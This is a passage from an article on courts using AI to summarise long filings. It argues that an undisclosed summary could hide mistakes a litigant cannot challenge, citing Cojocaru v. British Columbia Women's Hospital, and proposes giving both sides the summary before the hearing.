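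An appeal might not fix a mistake in a summary that was never disclosed to the litigant. Lee points to *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Centre*, in which a trial judge had copied large parts of the plaintiffs' argument into the judgment. The Supreme Court of Canada held that copying doesn't automatically invalidate a decision. The challenger must show that a reasonable person would conclude that the judge did not consider the issues independently. A litigant could hardly show that if he didn't know the summary existed.

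A court that wants to use AI to summarize long filings could give both sides the summary before the hearing and allow each a page to correct it. The appellant with the misdirected letter could then point out that the summary omitted it, and the respondent's lawyer could see which arguments the judge was likely to ask about.
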